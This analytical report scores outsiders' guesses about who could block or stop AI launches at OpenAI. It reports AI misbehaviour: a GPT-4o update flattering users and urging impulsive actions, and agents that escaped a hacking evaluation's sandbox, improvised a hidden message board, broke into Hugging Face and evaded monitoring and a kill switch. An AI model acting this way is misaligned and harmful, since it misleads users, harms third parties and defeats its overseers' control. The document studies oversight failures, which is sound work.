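On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

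A mapper with a cut-off of 28 April had the Preparedness Framework, then 13 days old, and could have made three bets from it:

- Nobody had grounds under the framework to block the update, because its categories cover severe harms such as biological weapons and not flattery.
- The people who tested the model could advise against a launch but not stop it. Under the framework, even the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation doesn't bind leadership.
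- No tester had raised a doubt, since a company is unlikely to release a model it has been warned about and withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), matched the first prediction. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

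The third inference was wrong. Before the launch, experienced staff had talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

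That makes the second bet correct, because testers with a veto could have stopped the launch. Their doubts were milder than the objections recorded in the earlier examples. They concerned tone and style, and nobody had named sycophancy as the problem. It is also unclear who overruled the testers, because OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model".

The case also shows that a list of launches built from announcements can be incomplete. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and it had made five major updates of this kind since GPT-4o came out. A mapper relying on such a list would have missed this one if the model had behaved well.

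Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. The framework has no such rule. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI attributed partly to the model's dishonesty, is consistent with the promise. OpenAI had published that promise 16 months earlier, but in a blog post, so a mapper who read only frameworks would have missed it.

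### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, an outsider who knew about the board would have guessed that it had evaluated the model before either company deployed it.

Insiders gave a different account in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. TechCrunch adds that the deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023. On this evidence, the prediction was wrong.

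The mistake comes partly from treating GPT-4 as having a single launch. The record should list a deployment in one country as a separate access tier, but outsiders had no announcement from which to date it. The map also included only OpenAI's own committees, so it left out another controller, Microsoft, which could release an OpenAI model to users without them.

The trial was less help with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert witness on nonprofit organisations to assume this was true, and the witness answered that a board can't accept such conduct. The answer is evidence about what boards should tolerate but not about what Altman did, because the witness would have given it whether or not the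 assumption was true.

Tasha McCauley, a member of the nonprofit board in 2023, gave more direct evidence. She testified that Altman had been dishonest about the GPT-4 Turbo launch and had wrongly invoked the company's legal department.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman's lawyers filed a brief objecting to the attacks on his credibility, according to Tech Brew. Neither reply addresses whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The link gets no score because the testimony is about what Altman told colleagues, and the claim that no review took place comes from Musk's lawyer.

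Witnesses in a lawsuit usually help one side, so a mapper should note when they say something that helps the other. Campbell agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Someone who only wanted to damage OpenAI would have been less likely to concede these points, which makes the rest of both witnesses' testimony somewhat more credible.

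### The 2024 safety tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August, 87 days later. As with the other late cards, the gap is weak evidence of when OpenAI ran its tests.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI employees said the safety team had about a week for its tests and felt pressure to finish in time for a launch date that was already set. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In both accounts the tests came before the launch, but the accounts differ on whether a bad result could still have delayed it.

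That difference matters for the map. If leadership had fixed the date regardless of the results, the tests informed the launch but could not delay it. If the team could have got another week by asking, the schedule was uncomfortable but the team could still have delayed the launch. The evidence for one account is anonymous and the evidence for the other comes from a company defending itself, so this link gets no score either.

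### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's account of July 2026 is the most detailed record of who could stop something at a lab, though it concerns a test rather than a launch. While the company was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, its agents escaped from their isolated environment, improvised a message board and broke into Hugging Face. The table combines *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

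| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
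| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal software server | The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
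| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its role public |

With a cut-off of 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, an outsider could have made four bets.

One inference was that OpenAI had learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it, because a company that already knew would hardly have waited five days to say so. This was correct on both accounts given in a later lawsuit, though the two sides disagree on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned from Hugging Face.

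Another inference was that nobody inside knew clearly who could stop a test. Carlucci and colleagues had found no named controller for pausing a model, but one might have existed without being made public. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It wouldn't have needed to promise these if its rules had already been clear, so this inference was also correct.

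The remaining two predictions were wrong. Developers' published accounts describe human review of flagged sessions after about 30 minutes, so an outsider would have expected someone who could stop a dangerous run to learn of it through monitoring within a day or so. But OpenAI hadn't switched on its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, for these evaluations. The earliest internal warning came in late May, about seven or eight weeks before OpenAI began to stop the runs. An outsider would have dated it to July, when the break-in happened.

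The 27 June entry is the most interesting one for an authority map. The on-call staff had effective authority over the run that day and let the agents continue. No published framework shows on-call staff with this authority, and outsiders learned of the decision only two months later.

The entries for May and July show that authority achieved little without information. The leaders who responded on 5 July had the power to keep the evaluations off. Instead, they repaired the server and let the evaluations resume, because the team that had seen the message board in May hadn't made its importance clear to them. Within three days the agents had rebuilt the board. In systems safety terms, the leaders acted on an outdated process model. A map that showed only who could give the order would have missed this cause.

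A person with the authority and information to stop a run may still lack a working switch. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left the company and published an essay citing a recent case in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. That judgment about culture can't be used to score a link in a map, but the failed switch is a reason for the map to record the right to stop a run separately from the means to do it.

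### How far to trust the company's account

Most of what outsiders know about who noticed the agents comes from OpenAI. The company also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the period from 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and wrote 91 pages, mainly on how the agents behaved and cooperated. The decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July all fall outside that week, so the outside review doesn't confirm the company's account of who had authority.

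OpenAI's wording also differed between two documents it published on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post summarising the report, it wrote that they "should have" done so. Only the second wording is an admission that someone failed to act, so a mapper should quote both.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says it improved the monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the case it had learned from, which is the same mistake as testing a map on the event that suggested it.

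California made harsher allegations in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims are unproven. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major lab has found. If the case gets as far as an exchange of documents, the internal messages of 27 June would be better evidence than anything published so far.

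### Four hits and four misses

In the table below, "power" links concern who may decide or stop something, and "knowledge" links concern who knew what and when.

| Case | The outsider's bet | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Nobody had grounds under the framework to block it | Power | Hit |
| GPT-4o update | Testers could advise but not stop it | Power | Hit |
| GPT-4o update | No tester had raised a doubt | Knowledge | Miss |
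| GPT-4 | The joint board evaluated it before any deployment | Power | Miss |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI learned of the break-in after the public did | Knowledge | Hit |
| Hugging Face | It was unclear inside who could stop a run | Power | Hit |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring would quickly alert someone able to stop it | Knowledge | Miss |
| Hugging Face | The earliest internal warning came in July | Knowledge | Miss |

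Four out of eight is the score expected from coin flips, but it is very little evidence about how good outsiders are. The exact 95 per cent (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which contains every true hit rate that would make the observed score reasonably unsurprising, runs from 16 to 84 per cent. The score is therefore consistent with outsiders being right anywhere from about one time in six to five times in six.

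Outsiders did better on power, with three hits out of four, than on knowledge, with one out of four. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for these hit rates run from about 19 to 99 per cent for power and from about 1 to 81 per cent for knowledge, so they overlap for most of their range. If the type of link made no difference, four hits spread at random over the eight links would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 49 per cent of the time.

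The eight links aren't independent either. Four come from one incident, and two of the misses have a common cause, because we would expect warnings to go unheeded where monitoring is patchy. Even with independent links, it would take roughly 70 to 80 to measure a true hit rate of 75 per cent to within ten points either way. No lab has had that many launches with a published insider account.

The wording of a link can also change its score. The mapper bet that the joint board evaluated GPT-4 before any deployment. If the bet had been only that the board's job was to review models, the same testimony would have made it a hit, and the score for power would be four out of four. If a reader doesn't accept Campbell's testimony, the link drops out, which leaves four out of seven.

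There is still good reason to expect outsiders to infer who has power more accurately than who knows what, because labs publish frameworks that set out who decides, while what a particular tester or on-call engineer knows stays in internal messages. The one correct inference about knowledge came from comparing the dates of two companies' announcements, which any outsider can do. A mapper can therefore put more weight on links about formal roles and the order of public events than on inferences about what people inside had or hadn't noticed. Silence is especially poor evidence that nobody had noticed a problem, since in both the GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases somebody had noticed something before the harm was done.

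### Cases that went wrong

All four correct inferences were that a control was missing, weak or slow, and two of the four wrong ones were that a control had worked. People seldom have a reason to describe a launch on which everyone did their job, so this pattern would appear even if outsiders were wrong to always assume the worst. OpenAI explained its review of the GPT-4o update because users had complained, and its monitoring because its agents had attacked another company. Witnesses described the Deployment Safety Board because Musk had sued.

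Suppose a lab makes 100 launches, and its safety body reviews 95 of them beforehand and misses five. Insiders later describe four of the five missed reviews but only two of the 95 completed ones. An outsider who always guesses that the review took place is right for 95 per cent of all launches, but for only two of the six that insiders describe, or 33 per cent. An outsider who always guesses that it did not is right for 5 per cent of all launches, but for 67 per cent of those six.

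This affects some links more than others. Whether a review took place or an alert reached the right person is strongly related to how a launch turned out, but whether a framework gives a committee a veto is not. An outsider's inferences about formal roles should therefore be about as accurate in good cases as in bad ones. Part of the gap between three out of four and one out of four may come from studying failures.

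Mappers can correct for this by finding inside accounts of ordinary launches. One is OpenAI's statement that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed its open-weight models before release, though the company wrote it. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could supply better accounts if their agreements let them publish dates. A mapper could also draw ten launches at random from the event record and ask the lab on what date the reviewing body finished each review, and whether anyone who could have stopped the launch asked for more time. Labs may decline to answer, or answer only for their smoothest launches, which would bias the sample in the other direction, so the record should include every refusal.
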